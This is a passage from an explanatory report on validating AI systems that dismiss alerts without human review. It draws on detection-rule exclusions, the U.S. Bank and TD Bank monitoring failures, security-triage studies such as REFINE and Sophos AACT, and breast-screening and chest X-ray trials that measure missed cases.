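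Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined 8,234 revisions to the rules' detection logic over nine years. They compared successive versions using a program that applied fixed criteria and involved no machine learning. It counted a revision as adding an exclusion if the set of exceptions grew and the rest of the rule did not become broader. By this measure, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, or 5.4 additions for every withdrawal. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 broader.

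An estimated 86.7% of the exclusions were still in force three years after maintainers added them, allowing for recent exclusions that the researchers could not yet follow for that long. When maintainers did remove an exclusion, about three quarters of the time they did so within a year of adding it. One maintainer had left a note in a rule asking users to replace a broad exclusion with the particular programs they ran, but the broad exclusion was still there three and a half years later.

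Exclusions were about as likely to remain in force whether or not their rule was the only one in the collection that covered a given attack technique. Of the 71 exclusions on rules that were the only coverage, 63 (89%) were still in force, compared with 86% on rules with some overlap. The first group is small, and maintainers had removed only eight of its exclusions, so the comparison could miss a moderate difference. It still counts against the idea that maintainers take special care to revisit exclusions when no other rule covers the technique.

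The classifier was reasonably accurate. One of the researchers labelled 120 revisions by hand and could not decide on 27. No second person labelled them, so it is unknown how often two labellers would have disagreed. Among the revisions the researcher could judge, the classifier had marked 58 as added exclusions and was right about 48, a precision of 0.828. Its estimated recall was 0.911. At that precision, about 1,360 of the 1,642 additions are genuine, and errors of this size cannot explain the imbalance between additions and withdrawals.

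An old exclusion may still be appropriate, because the software that caused the false alarms may still be in use and harmless. The study could not check this because it examined only the rules, not any organisation running them. Security teams may also adjust their own copies of SigmaHQ, which is a shared library, although many organisations inherit its exclusions without reading the changes.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because analysts usually review a rule after it raises an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alerts that might have led someone to reconsider it. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the early removals, and it applies equally to an AI that closes or suppresses alerts. The problem of inheritance also applies to such an AI if many customers buy the same model.

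The 86.7% figure should not be assumed to hold for models. A maintainer adds an exclusion to a rule deliberately, and it stays until somebody edits the rule, whereas each retraining of a model can open, move or close gaps without anyone deciding to. A model's gaps are also harder to find, because there is no written exclusion for a reviewer to read, question or give an expiry date.

### U.S. Bank's tests below the threshold

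Two American banking cases show what can happen when an organisation learns about a gap and when it never looks for one. In both cases, people rather than AI decided what the monitoring software would leave out.

U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the country, limited the number of alerts its software raised. In 2018 its parent company agreed to pay a $528 million penalty in return for a two-year deferral of criminal charges. It also accepted federal prosecutors' statement of facts as true (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2018).

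Each month, the software scored transactions by how unusual they were for the customer. The bank fixed the number of alerts instead of raising one for every score above a given level of risk. The number was 1,500 a month in 2004 and only 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown. The bank also had 22 rules that searched for particular patterns, and it capped the alerts from the six that produced the most. For much of the period it had 25 to 30 investigators, and internal documents show that staffing increasingly determined the limits.

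From at least 2007, the bank's investigators checked for missed suspicious activity by reviewing samples of cases that fell just short of raising an alert, a practice now often called below-the-line sampling. By October 2009 they had reviewed 47 such cases, and 17 (36%) had led to a suspicious activity report, though the memo that gave these numbers put the rate at 26%. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests reported average rates of 30% to 80% for the four rules tested. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), gives the average as 50%.

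These rates are very high compared with the example bank, where only 2% of all alerts deserve a report. The samples were small and came from just under the cut-off, where suspicious cases are likely to be most common, so they do not represent everything the bank left out. They were still strong evidence that the cut-off was too high. Staff on the committee that set it wanted to lower it, but the bank did not have enough investigators to handle the extra alerts.

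In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers the tests identified would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who came up with this argument admitted that it was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had crossed the threshold. According to the agreed facts, the bank stopped mainly because the tests kept finding reportable cases that it lacked the resources to deal with.

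A new anti-money-laundering officer then ordered an end to the monthly limit on score-based alerts. In February 2013 staff replaced it with fixed score thresholds, chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month, the same as before. This detail is the most relevant to AI because a removal threshold can look like a judgement about risk when the organisation has set it to match the number of analysts, and no one can tell which from the score alone.

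Another of the bank's settings created a gap in its monitoring of customers it already had some reason to watch. Once the rules had raised an alert on an account, they could not raise another for 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was and even if the first alert had led to a report. A limited review of three rules in 2013 found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that investigators would have found worthwhile.

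The bank later reviewed six months of past activity. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* states that this review produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports. About 9% of the extra alerts led to a report, far below the rates in the tests. A lower rate would be expected if suspicious cases become rarer further from the cut-off, but the review also covered other failings, such as money transfers that the bank had not monitored.

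### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

Testing cases just below a threshold can find a gap only if the monitoring system scores those transactions or applies a rule to them. TD Bank, a US bank that pleaded guilty in 2024, admitted in the agreed facts that its automated monitoring had left out all domestic electronic transfers between banks made through the clearing-house system, most cheques, and many other types of transaction. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the software did not examine 92% of transactions by number, or 74% by value (about $18.3 trillion).

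Since 2008, TD Bank had not systematically reviewed whether its decisions to exclude whole types of transaction from monitoring were still appropriate. Not all of these transactions were high-risk, and no bank needs to watch every kind of payment equally closely, but employees pointed out the gap several times and proposed ways to close it. In 2011 the bank also switched off several rules about large cash movements by businesses, intending to recalibrate and restore them, but they stayed off until late 2022.

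Some of the losses from such a gap came to light only after outsiders intervened. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes an investment fraud that sent more than 3,000 suspicious transactions through the bank, nearly half of them by cheque. The bank began to report the activity only after an inquiry from law enforcement. The bank neither admitted nor denied this part of FinCEN's account.

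TD Bank also had a control that did little in practice. In 2020 it added payments from Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, to two rules designed for larger bank transfers. One raised an alert when a customer received more than $10,000 in five days, and the other when a customer sent more than $9,000. Personal Zelle payments had a limit of $10,000 over 30 days, so the rules covered activity that, according to the agreed facts, "effectively could not occur through Zelle". Executives nevertheless told a regulator in 2021 that the bank was monitoring Zelle payments with these rules. A list of which rules covered which products would have shown Zelle as covered.

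TD Bank's executives knew about threshold testing. After another US bank, evidently U.S. Bank, settled a case in February 2018 that involved stopping such tests, a senior TD Bank executive told colleagues that TD Bank did a lot of testing below each threshold. In fact, it tested only one of its roughly 40 rules from 2018 to 2022. The Department of Justice attributes this to competing priorities and limited resources.

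## What validation must show before an AI may remove alerts

After their monitoring was live, U.S. Bank stopped looking for missed cases and TD Bank hardly looked. A bank that plans to let an AI remove alerts is better able to look for them before launch, while analysts still see every alert and the AI's mistakes do no harm. Validation means testing, before launch and after major changes, whether a system is fit for its stated use. An AI that removes alerts needs different tests from one that ranks them, because a system can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

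### Why a good ranking does not justify removal

A ranking tool is useful if it puts important cases early in the queue. A common measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Schubert and colleagues used for their electrocardiogram models. For alerts, it is the chance that a real alert scores higher than a harmless one. Henze (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, used it to test a method that security centres already use to cut false alerts. Across eight sets of alerts, some versions of the method averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by severity. The AUROC covers every possible cut-off, so it suits a comparison meant for teams of all sizes.

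A team that knows how much of its queue it can read can use a more direct measure, the share of attacks that would appear in that part. *CT0* (2026) describes a test of a cybersecurity model on 1.59 million alerts, combined into about 47,000 groups. If analysts had read only the top quarter of the model's queue, they would have seen 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks. Sorting by a simple count would have shown them 42.4%, and a random order about 25%.

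Before an AI removes alerts, the organisation needs to know how many real cases would fall below the threshold, what kinds they are, and how uncertain those figures are. Overall accuracy, the share of alerts the AI classifies correctly, can be higher for a worse system. The example bank's AI removes 59,940 harmless alerts and keeps 1,940 reportable ones, so its accuracy is about 62%. If it removed every alert, including all the reportable ones, its accuracy would be 98%.

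The AUROC fails less obviously. Suppose two models both have an AUROC of 0.9. Model A scores each of the 2,000 reportable alerts above exactly 90% of the harmless ones. Model B scores 1,800 reportable alerts above every harmless one and the other 200 below every harmless one. If the bank removes the 60,000 lowest-scoring alerts, it loses no reportable alerts with A and 200 with B. For ranking, B is probably the better choice, since analysts would reach 1,800 reportable alerts before any harmless ones. With A, they would first have to review 9,800 harmless alerts.

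The Dutch Banking Association warns that the AUROC can look deceptively high when real cases are rare, and it prefers the area under the precision–recall curve. That measure depends mostly on the top of the ranking, so B's lead over A would be even larger here, at about 0.9 to less than 0.2. The Association also tells banks to report precision and recall at the threshold they will use, and recall at that threshold is what distinguishes A from B.

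Published results sometimes leave readers to calculate what share of the alerts needing action a system dismissed. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) tested a group of cooperating language-model agents on security alerts. Its main results include a false-positive rate of 14.2% and F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.78 for alerts that needed action and 0.86 for the rest. Together these figures imply a recall of about 78%, so the agents dismissed more than a fifth of the alerts that needed action. That might be tolerable in a tool that ranks alerts, but it would be hard to defend in one that closes them.

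### Putting a price on a missed alarm

Some evaluations build the cost of a miss into the score. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*, set up a public competition to silence false alarms about five life-threatening heart rhythms. Each entry had to decide which alarms to keep and which to silence, and the organisers scored it with this formula:

$$\text{Score}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+5\times FN}$$

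TP is the number of true alarms kept, TN the false alarms silenced, FP the false alarms left on, and FN the true alarms silenced. The best entry scored 81.39 out of 100 using only data from before the alarm. In a second event, where software could use another 30 seconds of data, the best score was 85.04.

For a strong entry, silencing a true alarm lowers the score four to five times as much as leaving a false one on. Whether that penalty is large enough depends on how common real alerts are. With the example bank's numbers, the AI would score about 62, and removing every alert would score about 91. The weight on a miss would have to rise from 5 to about 32 before the AI scored higher. A formula like this can rank competitors on the same data, but it does not determine how many misses an organisation should accept.

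### Setting the limit and checking the labels

The organisation should set that limit for a particular use before anyone sees the results. A recall figure applies only to one threshold and one stream of alerts. *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, published by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, says a bank must explain and agree its risk appetite for missing suspicious activity, so that the model has a tolerance to meet. The example bank might require recall of at least 95% overall and at least 80% for each laundering method. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security system that requires every model update to reach a minimum recall before deployment and sends highly uncertain decisions to a person.

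Measuring recall requires knowing which alerts were real, and past analyst decisions don't show this reliably. Suppose analysts recognise 79% of the cases that deserve a report. An AI that copied their decisions perfectly would have a measured recall of 100%, although it would miss 21% of the real cases. According to the Dutch Banking Association, transaction monitoring has no gold standard for labels. Reports to the authorities and account closures come later than an analyst's first escalation, but they are not necessarily more accurate labels.

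The heart-alarm competition had better labels than most. Expert annotators reviewed each alarm, and Clifford and colleagues kept only those with at least two reviewers and a two-thirds majority. This made the data cleaner but the test easier, because a working system must also handle alarms that experts cannot agree on. A bank could ask experienced investigators to fully review a sample of alerts, including ones the AI would remove, without showing them the AI's scores. Unclear cases should stay in the results, perhaps counted first as true alerts and then as false ones to see how much they change the results.

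The test alerts should also be more recent than the alerts used to build the system. If a developer picks test alerts at random from several years of data, the AI may be trained on Tuesday's alerts from an attack and tested on Monday's. It will then perform better in the test than it would against a new attack. The Dutch Banking Association adds that all the data about one client should go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the model may learn the habits of particular clients instead of patterns that apply to new ones.

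### What a test without misses can prove

Suppose the AI removes none of the *n* real cases in a test. If its true recall is *r* and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is $r^n$. A system with 90% recall would miss none of eight cases 43% of the time, so a clean result on eight cases doesn't show that recall is higher than 90%.

By the usual convention, a test rules out a value of recall if such a good result would then have had less than a 5% chance. The lowest value that survives, *L*, satisfies $L^n = 0.05$, which gives

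$$L = 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is the one-sided 95% lower bound on recall after zero misses.

| Real cases tested, none missed | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 8 | 69% |
| 40 | 93% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Only attacks count towards *n*, so the bound is still 69% for a test with 10,000 alerts if only eight are attacks. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect recall for a language-model agent on six invented alerts. Simple rules had a recall of 0.75 on the same alerts, so four of the six represented attacks. With only four attacks, the agent's result is consistent with a recall as low as 47%.

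The cases must also be independent and resemble those the AI will face in use. The 1,101 alerts from the Illinois break-in all came from one attack. A model that recognised one of them would probably recognise many of the others, so they provide much less evidence than 1,101 independent cases would.

Requiring zero misses can cause good systems to fail validation. The example bank's AI has a true recall of 97%, and it would catch all of 59 reportable cases only 17% of the time. To have a good chance of showing that recall is above 95%, the bank should allow some misses and test on roughly 600 reportable cases. With 2,000 such cases a year, it could collect them in under four months. Student accounts supply only 80 cases a year, so equally strong evidence about them would take more than seven years to collect.

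Few organisations would wait that long. They could accept weaker evidence for rare kinds of case, or exclude those cases from the AI and give up some of the savings. Excluding them is safer but awkward, because a bank usually learns which laundering method a customer used only after an investigation. It would have to select the excluded alerts by something it knows in advance, such as the account type or the rule that raised the alert.

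Results by kind of threat are still worth reporting. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested a system called AIDA on 1,247 security alerts, and 99.3% of the alerts it dismissed were harmless. AIDA caught 124 of the 126 alerts about directory enumeration (an attacker guessing the names of files and folders on a website) and 93 of the 94 about scans of WordPress sites. It caught one of the two alerts about an attacker gaining higher privileges and none of the three about service scanning.

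That makes 218 out of 225, or 97%, the same recall as the example bank's, with every alert from one kind of attack missed. The researchers acknowledge that three alerts are too few to establish a coverage gap. A system that caught 63% of service-scanning alerts would still miss three in a row 5% of the time. But the three misses are a good reason to collect more examples before letting AIDA close service-scanning alerts.

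Comparisons between types of alert are more reliable when each type has more alerts. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent missed 14 of 475 real security alerts. It missed 0.7% of the alerts for password-guessing attacks and 6.0% of those for misconfigured systems.

### REFINE and the danger of choosing a system on its test data

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) goes further than most by building the zero-miss requirement into how the system is developed. At a large company's security centre, a language model follows written instructions to decide whether to dismiss or escalate each alert. REFINE tests the instructions on past alerts, shows a language model which decisions were wrong and why, and has it revise the instructions. After many rounds, REFINE chooses the most accurate version that missed no threats in a set of 100 past alerts. If no version qualifies, all alerts go to people.

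Chen and colleagues did this separately for four kinds of alert, then tested the chosen instructions on 150 later alerts of each kind. The recall figures are averages over three runs.

| Kind of alert | Threats among 100 past alerts | Threats among 150 later alerts | Recall on later alerts | Lower bound from later alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 50 | 66 | 1.0 | 96% |
| Suspicious programs | 40 | 60 | 0.807 | Formula needs zero misses |
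| Password theft | 8 | 19 | 1.0 | 85% |
| Remote control by an attacker | 9 | 5 | 1.0 | 55% |

Recall on the past alerts was 1.0 for all four kinds because REFINE required it. For suspicious programs, applying the formula to the 40 past threats would suggest that recall was at least 93%. On later alerts, the system missed about 12 of 60 threats.

The formula assumes that a developer finalizes a system before testing it. REFINE used the same 100 alerts to revise the instructions and to choose among the versions, which makes a perfect result much less surprising. A version with a true recall of 80% has about a 17% chance of catching all eight past password thefts. If a developer tries ten such versions with independent errors and picks the one that catches the most thefts, there is an 84% chance that the chosen version will have caught all eight.

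Luck is a very unlikely explanation for the result on suspicious programs, because a version with 80% recall would catch all 40 past threats only once in about 7,500 tries. But REFINE revised the instructions in response to mistakes on particular alerts, so the instructions could come to fit those 40 threats without working as well on others. The later threats may also have been harder or different. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and either would make the 93% figure wrong.

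Recall fell further with ACE, a competing method that has no recall requirement. Chen and colleagues searched ACE's candidate versions for the most accurate one that had caught all 40 past threats. Where such a version existed, its recall on the later alerts averaged 0.575. REFINE's 0.807 was the best result of any method they tested on suspicious programs, so its approach seems to help, but perfect recall on the past alerts was little evidence by itself of high recall on later ones.

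The later alerts played no part in building the system, so the formula applies to them, within its usual limits. It gives reasonable support for the phishing result and very little for the remote control result, where there were only five threats. The labels were the analysts' ordinary daily decisions, so a recall of 1.0 means that the system escalated everything the analysts had escalated, including any mistakes. It does not measure how the system handled threats they had dismissed.

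The password-theft results show that accuracy can favor the less safe system. GEPA, another rival, was right on 87% of the later alerts but missed about half of the threats, while REFINE was right on only 54% and missed none. Most of the harmless alerts in that period came from programs that did not appear in the past alerts, and REFINE escalated many of them. This adds work for analysts, but for a system that removes alerts, escalating harmless ones is safer than missing threats. Chen and colleagues accept that a perfect record on past alerts cannot guarantee future recall, and they plan to catch later misses through checks after launch.

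The same problem can occur in ordinary testing. *SENTINEL-RL* proposes a minimum recall for every update, but a team that keeps adjusting a failed update until it passes on the same test cases is also using its test data to choose a system. The team needs some fresh cases for the final decision.

### Running in shadow mode

A bank can get fresh cases by running the AI in shadow mode. The AI scores live alerts and software records which ones it would have removed, but all of them still go to analysts. The bank freezes the model and threshold at the start and hides the scores from the analysts so that they don't review low-scoring alerts less carefully.

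This shows the bank how people judge alerts below the threshold, information it will mostly lose once removal begins. It also exposes practical faults that a test on stored data may miss, such as a data feed that arrives after the AI has decided.

In three months, the example bank would have about 500 reportable cases, around 15 of them below the threshold. If all of those were in student accounts, the list of alerts the AI would have removed would include about 15 of the period's 20 student-account cases, and the pattern would be easy to see. Shadow mode can therefore expose a large coverage gap quickly, but ruling out a small one takes much longer. Even if the AI missed none of the 20 student-account cases, the lower bound on recall for those accounts would be only 86%.

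The analysts will also miss some reportable cases. If they miss the same kinds of case as the AI, which is likely when the AI learned from their decisions, the shadow run will show no disagreement on those cases. Someone else therefore needs to fully investigate some of the alerts that both the AI and the analysts judged harmless.

Banks have been sceptical of parallel runs, a related practice in which an old system and its replacement operate side by side for a set period. The Dutch Banking Association says they are not required by default. The Wolfsberg Group calls them an artefact of less advanced testing environments and prefers to test new models on historical data. That approach is reasonable if analysts reviewed all the historical alerts carefully, since the bank can then evaluate the new model without waiting months.

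The argument is weaker when an earlier AI has already been removing alerts, since nobody knows which of the removed alerts were real. A shadow run would help only if the bank also stopped the old model from removing alerts for a while, or at least exempted a random share of alerts from removal.

### Six months of automated closing at Sophos

Most results so far come from tests, but *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that closed alerts in live use at Sophos, a company that monitors computer networks for other organisations. Over six months, the system handled about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them before an analyst saw them, with a reported false negative rate of 1.36%.

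AACT predicts whether an analyst would make an alert part of an investigation. It relies mainly on what analysts did with similar alerts over the previous day, week and month. These include alerts of the same type, both at the same customer and across all customers, and alerts that involve the same user or machine. When analysts start investigating a type of alert, new alerts of that type get higher scores within minutes, without retraining. AACT closes alerts whose predicted probability falls below a threshold and sends the rest to analysts with a score and the main reasons for it.

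AACT's test results show why the choice of threshold matters. On past alerts it had an AUROC of 0.93, but at a threshold of 0.5 its recall was only 78%. With a lower threshold, it could close 34% of alerts and miss 1.5% of those that belonged in an investigation. The test left out 728,834 of the 1.2 million alerts because the live system had already closed them, and Turcotte and colleagues did not want AACT to learn from its own decisions. Excluding them was sensible, but the test therefore cannot show whether any of them were real cases, which is an instance of the selective labels problem.

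The live figure of 1.36% comes from a sample of alerts that AACT would have closed but that went to analysts instead. Turcotte and colleagues made sure the sample covered each category of alert, which helps with rare kinds. The number of real alerts missed depends heavily on what the 1.36% is a share of. In their other results, the false negative rate is the share of real alerts that the system missed, and that definition would put live recall at 98.6%. But a sample of closed alerts most directly measures the share of closures that were wrong. If 1.36% of the roughly 1.9 million closures were wrong, the system missed about 26,000 real alerts. If it missed 1.36% of real alerts, and real alerts were as common as in the original 1.2 million alerts (about 13%), the number would be nearer 6,000.

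Many of those missed alerts probably did little harm. In all but two cases, the same security event had set off other alerts that AACT handled correctly, so analysts still had a chance to find it. Both exceptions happened because analysts had mislabelled earlier alerts. Customers often report such mistakes, and Sophos corrects them, but an attack that neither the analysts nor the customer recognised would not appear in these figures.

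Counting attacks as well as alerts can also make a system look worse. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gave a language model the alerts from a simulated network and asked it which ones an analyst should see. The model closed about 90% of the false alarms. Depending on the run, it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts for which it had been given evidence of an attack. Of the 73 attacks, 39 had originally produced an alert, and 12 to 17 of those had no alert left in the queue.

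Those results are more recent than AACT's and much worse, but they come from a simulation in which every attack was known. Sophos measured AACT largely against its analysts' judgement. Some of the difference may therefore come from the quality of the labels, so it does not show which system is better.

### Must a new system catch everything the old one caught?

Suppose the example bank has good labels, recent test data and a shadow run, and finds 60 reportable cases below the threshold. It still has to decide whether that is acceptable. It could require the new system to catch every case the old one would have caught, or it could require the new system to do better overall.

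The Dutch Banking Association rejects the first standard, which it calls "no SAR left behind" (a SAR is a suspicious activity report). It considers some misses inevitable and asks for a net improvement, such as more reports in total, fewer false positives, or fewer missed cases for a similar amount of work. The Wolfsberg Group goes further and argues that a new system should not try to replicate the old one. It says imprecise old rules led banks to file many low-quality reports, and that a better system may rightly ignore some activity that banks used to report.

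There is a good case for this view. An old system's reports include only the cases it detected, so a no-loss rule counts any of those cases that the new system misses, but not the cases the old system missed, even if the new one finds them. A strict rule could keep a bad system in place for years because every replacement would lose something. Banks have an interest in the looser standard because it makes new systems cheaper to approve, but this does not make the argument wrong.

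However, the argument works better for replacing a detector than for removing its alerts. A new detector can find cases that the old rules missed, but a model that closes alerts from existing rules can by itself only lose cases. Any gain has to come from analysts who use the time they save to investigate the remaining alerts better, and a test of the model cannot show that they will. The bank would need to measure the analysts' work with and without alert removal. The gain might disappear if the bank cut the number of analysts after launch.

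One of the Association's examples of net improvement, fewer false positives, is also too easy a standard for an AI that removes alerts. Almost any such AI will reduce false positives, even one that removes alerts at random.

A more serious objection is that a net gain can hide a new coverage gap. Suppose the example bank's AI loses 60 of the 80 student-account cases and nothing else, and that analysts, who now have more time, recognise 88% of the cases they see, up from 79%. They would find about 1,707 cases instead of 1,580, an improvement of 8%, but only 18 student-account cases instead of 63. A bank that looked only at the total would approve the system, even though it made laundering through student accounts much safer for criminals, who could then use that method more.

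Both organisations partly anticipate this. The Association wants banks to show improvement for individual laundering risks as well as overall, and to check that no single risk dominates the missed cases. The Wolfsberg Group says banks should examine the quality of the reports that the old system would have produced but the new one misses. If a bank expects another control to catch those cases, it should confirm that the control does so before switching over.

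With these additions, net improvement is the better standard for most banks. The example bank could lose 60 scattered cases if its analysts found more than 60 elsewhere, but it could not lose 60 cases from one method. The bank should also read the files of the lost cases, because a count does not show whether they were minor or serious.

A no-loss rule is easier to defend for a monitor that detects a stopped heart. The old alarms report a physical event that experts can verify afterwards, and catching more events in other patients does not help the patient whose alarm the system silenced. Clifford and colleagues asked competitors to reduce false alarms with "minimal or no effect" on true ones, but their scoring formula still allowed an entry to silence a true alarm if it also silenced enough false ones.

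## Evidence from medical imaging AI that clears scans without a human reader

Sophos judged its system largely by its own analysts' decisions, so an attack that the analysts failed to recognise did not count as a miss. Breast screening has better ways to check for errors. Two radiologists often read each mammogram, a biopsy can settle whether a suspicious area is cancer, and a tumour that everyone overlooked will usually grow until the woman or her doctor notices it. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening round. Not every interval cancer is a mistake, because some were too small to see on the earlier scan, but doctors diagnose them regardless of how the AI and the radiologists classified that scan.

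An AI that reports a screening scan as normal without a radiologist opening it does much the same thing as the example bank's AI when it closes an alert. The difference is that no detector has flagged the scan. American regulators first had to decide in the 1990s whether to allow this kind of automated clearance.

### Cervical slides filed without review

Laboratory technicians examine Pap smear slides, which hold cells from the cervix, under a microscope for signs of cancer or its precursors. AutoPap, a machine made by NeoPath and later sold as FocalPoint, examined the slides automatically. The FDA first approved it to recheck slides that technicians had already called negative, so it could find abnormalities they had missed, but a technician still read every slide.

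NeoPath then asked to let AutoPap screen slides first and set some aside with no manual evaluation. An FDA advisory panel rejected the request in September 1996, according to Citeline's *In Brief*, and the company returned in August 1997 with prospective data from about 31,500 slides. Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that the trial behind the 1998 approval covered more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. AutoPap reduced false negatives and false positives compared with standard practice at the time.

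The FDA's approval allowed AutoPap to classify up to 25% of the slides it processed as needing no further review, according to beudamed's copy of the FDA entry. AutoPap also had to select at least 15% for a second manual review, and laboratories could not use it on slides they had designated high-risk. When the FDA later extended the approval to another type of slide, it kept both percentages, according to a copy of the decision on PubAnnotation.

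Under the 25% ceiling, the machine could file 25,000 of a laboratory's 100,000 slides unread. People would read the other 75,000 and look again at 15,000 or more of them. The second review catches technicians' mistakes but does not test the slides that the machine filed, because only slides that people have already read get a second review. For the machine-filed slides, the laboratory depended on the original trial, the 25% ceiling and the exclusion of high-risk patients. A laboratory can exclude high-risk cases more easily than a bank can, since a patient's history may show that she is at high risk before anyone looks at the slide.

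Some newer cervical software still relies on a human reader. The Genius system, which the FDA has also authorised, uses AI to select suspicious cells from a digital image and shows them to a person alongside the whole sample.

### Mammograms cleared in Córdoba

Much of the early evidence on mammograms came from running AI on old scans. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 Swedish simulation by Dembrower and colleagues, which used scans from 547 women with cancer and 6,817 without. Scans that the AI scored below a threshold went to a hypothetical "no radiologist" stream. The researchers concluded that many women's scans could skip the radiologist without missing any cancer that radiologists would have detected, and that AI might halve the workload. However, 7% of the women in the sample had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, and no radiologist changed how they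 worked.

AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, prospectively tested letting AI clear scans without a human reader. It included 31,301 women who attended routine breast screening between March 2022 and January 2024, and Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, every scan went through two procedures. In the standard one, two radiologists read it without AI. In the other, a commercial program called Transpara gave the scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 1 to 7 were classed as normal without human review, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

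The AI cleared 19,917 scans, or 63.6%. The AI procedure still found 228 cancers, against 198 for standard reading. Of the 252 cancers found in total, both procedures found 174, only the AI procedure found 54, and only standard reading found 24. The AI had cleared the scans for 11 of those 24. The other 13 had gone to radiologists, who did not act on them.

The miss rate among cleared scans was 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,800, and 96% of the 252 known cancers still reached a human. Clearing the same number of scans at random would have missed about 160 of them. AITIC was a very large shadow run, because standard double reading continued alongside and no woman depended on the AI alone. It is much stronger evidence than a simulation on selected old scans, but it does not show how a clinic would perform once nobody read the cleared scans.

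The 15% rise in detection must have come from the help that radiologists received with the remaining scans, because leaving scans unread cannot find a cancer. If the clinic had kept that help and had radiologists read every scan, it might have found up to 11 more of the known cancers. This would have taken 39,834 extra readings, or about 3,600 for each cancer. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably decide that their time is better spent elsewhere, but the rise in detection does not show whether that is the right choice.

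Nine of the 11 misses were in tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a layered image of the breast, although it accounted for fewer than half of the scans. Based on the workload reduction for each type of scan in Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the estimated miss rates were about 1 in 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis scans and 1 in 5,400 cleared ordinary mammograms. If every cleared scan had carried the same risk of a miss, there would have been a less than 2% chance of nine or more of the 11 misses being in tomosynthesis. Almost all of the extra detections came from ordinary mammograms, so a clinic that used only tomosynthesis would have taken on most of the risk for little of the benefit.

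More women also had to return for further tests, 5.5% compared with 4.8%. (Screening programmes call this the recall rate, which is different from recall as the share of real cases caught.) This was a relative increase of 14.8%, and the trial had allowed for only 5%, so the AI procedure failed on this measure. Allegretto reports that it passed, but the figures do not support this.

### Cancers that neither reading found

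AITIC could count a miss only if one of the two procedures found the cancer. A tumour that the AI cleared and both standard readers overlooked would appear in neither total. OncoDaily notes that the paired design could not assess interval cancers. Doctors treat any tumour that either procedure detects, so it cannot appear later as an interval cancer and count against the procedure that missed it.

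MASAI, a Swedish trial, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) defines as those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a negative result. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). That is roughly 82 cancers with AI and 93 without.

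At the Swedish rate for ordinary double reading, the women in Córdoba would have had about 55 interval cancers. The AI procedure may have found some of them early, and the two populations differ, but 55 is five times the 11 known misses. The most important unanswered question about AITIC is probably how many such cancers were in scans the AI cleared. The clinic could still check whether the AI had cleared the scans of women who later developed cancer.

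MASAI does not show that clearing scans without a human reader is safe. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and highlighted suspicious areas for them. Jessie Gommers, the first author of the trial's results, says in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* that the method still requires at least one radiologist per scan. MASAI had the best outcome measure, but the trial that did test removing scans from human reading could not use it.

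### Normal chest X-rays

An AI that clears chest X-rays has to rule out every important abnormality instead of one disease. There is usually no biopsy to check the AI against, so researchers compare it with either a panel of specialists or the original radiologist's report, and this choice greatly affects the results.

Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), tested an AI on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals, using labels from three chest radiologists. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* identifies the AI as ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit. ChestLink wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, including one of the 617 with critical findings, which gave it a recall of 99.1% for abnormal X-rays. The radiologists' original reports had identified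 only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. However, ChestLink correctly cleared only 120 normal X-rays, which was 28% of the normal ones and 7.8% of the total.

The low figure for the original reports undermines studies that assume such reports are correct. One of these compared ChestLink with 82,761 past reports in the UK, which language software had sorted into normal and abnormal. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* says that ChestLink cleared 9,821 X-rays, disagreed with the clinician's report on 426 of them, and made 15 errors that the researchers considered clinically significant, or 0.15% of cleared X-rays. The comparison would not detect a tumour that both the clinician and ChestLink overlooked, because it would record their results as an agreement.

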